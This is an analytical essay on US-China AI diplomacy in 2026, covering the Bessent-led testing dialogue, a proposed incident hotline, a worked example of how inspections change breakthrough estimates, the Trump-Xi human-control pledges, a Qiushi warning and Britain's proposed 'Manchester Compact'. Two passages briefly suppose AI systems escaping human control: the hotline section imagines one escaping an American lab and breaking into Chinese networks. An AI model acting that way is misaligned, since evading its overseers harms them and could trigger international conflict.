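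U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the U.S. and Chinese governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The dialogue contains no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

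The incident channel bears more directly on mutual fear than anything else the two governments have agreed. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and broke into Chinese networks, Chinese officials might think the United States had attacked them. A quick warning from Washington could prevent a mistaken response. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what would happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

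A hotline is also much more useful if the caller can offer evidence. In an earlier example, one alarm from an intelligence agency meant a 15 percent chance that a rival had made a decisive breakthrough. If the rival would deny it whether or not it was true, a denial leaves the chance at 15 percent. Suppose instead that the rival can invite inspectors to the suspected site, and that it would satisfy them 90 percent of the time if it had made no breakthrough, but only 10 percent of the time if it had. The chance of a breakthrough then falls to 2 percent if the inspectors are satisfied and rises to 61 percent if they are not. The governments would have to agree on such visits beforehand, because a frightened government might not wait to negotiate the terms.

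### Wider promises to keep humans in control

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the control of nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which is a vague term.

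Keeping humans involved in military decisions could make an accidental attack less likely, which would lower P in Schelling's model. But it would not make either country less afraid of losing the race, and each would find it very hard to check what the other's officers were doing in a crisis.

Concern about losing control of AI has also grown in Chinese official sources. A November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, said that advanced models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered this the strongest warning of its kind in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

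Such statements matter because mutual restraint is much easier to sustain when both governments expect a reckless race to hurt them. But leaders can easily make them without meaning them. Baliga and Sjöström found that this kind of "cheap talk" can still prevent an arms race, but only under narrow conditions. Inspections or limits on training would be better evidence that the leaders meant what they said.

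On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", with provisions on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Disclosure and independent checks could give rivals better warning if they covered the models that companies use internally, which may be far ahead of the public ones. A general promise of human oversight would help less, because a country can fear a rival's AI even when the rival fully controls it.

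The United States was making it harder for China to keep up. Its new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the restrictions to test the improved relations. A longer American lead might give inspectors more time before the final sprint to AGI, but it would also give China less reason to accept a limit that froze both countries where they stood.
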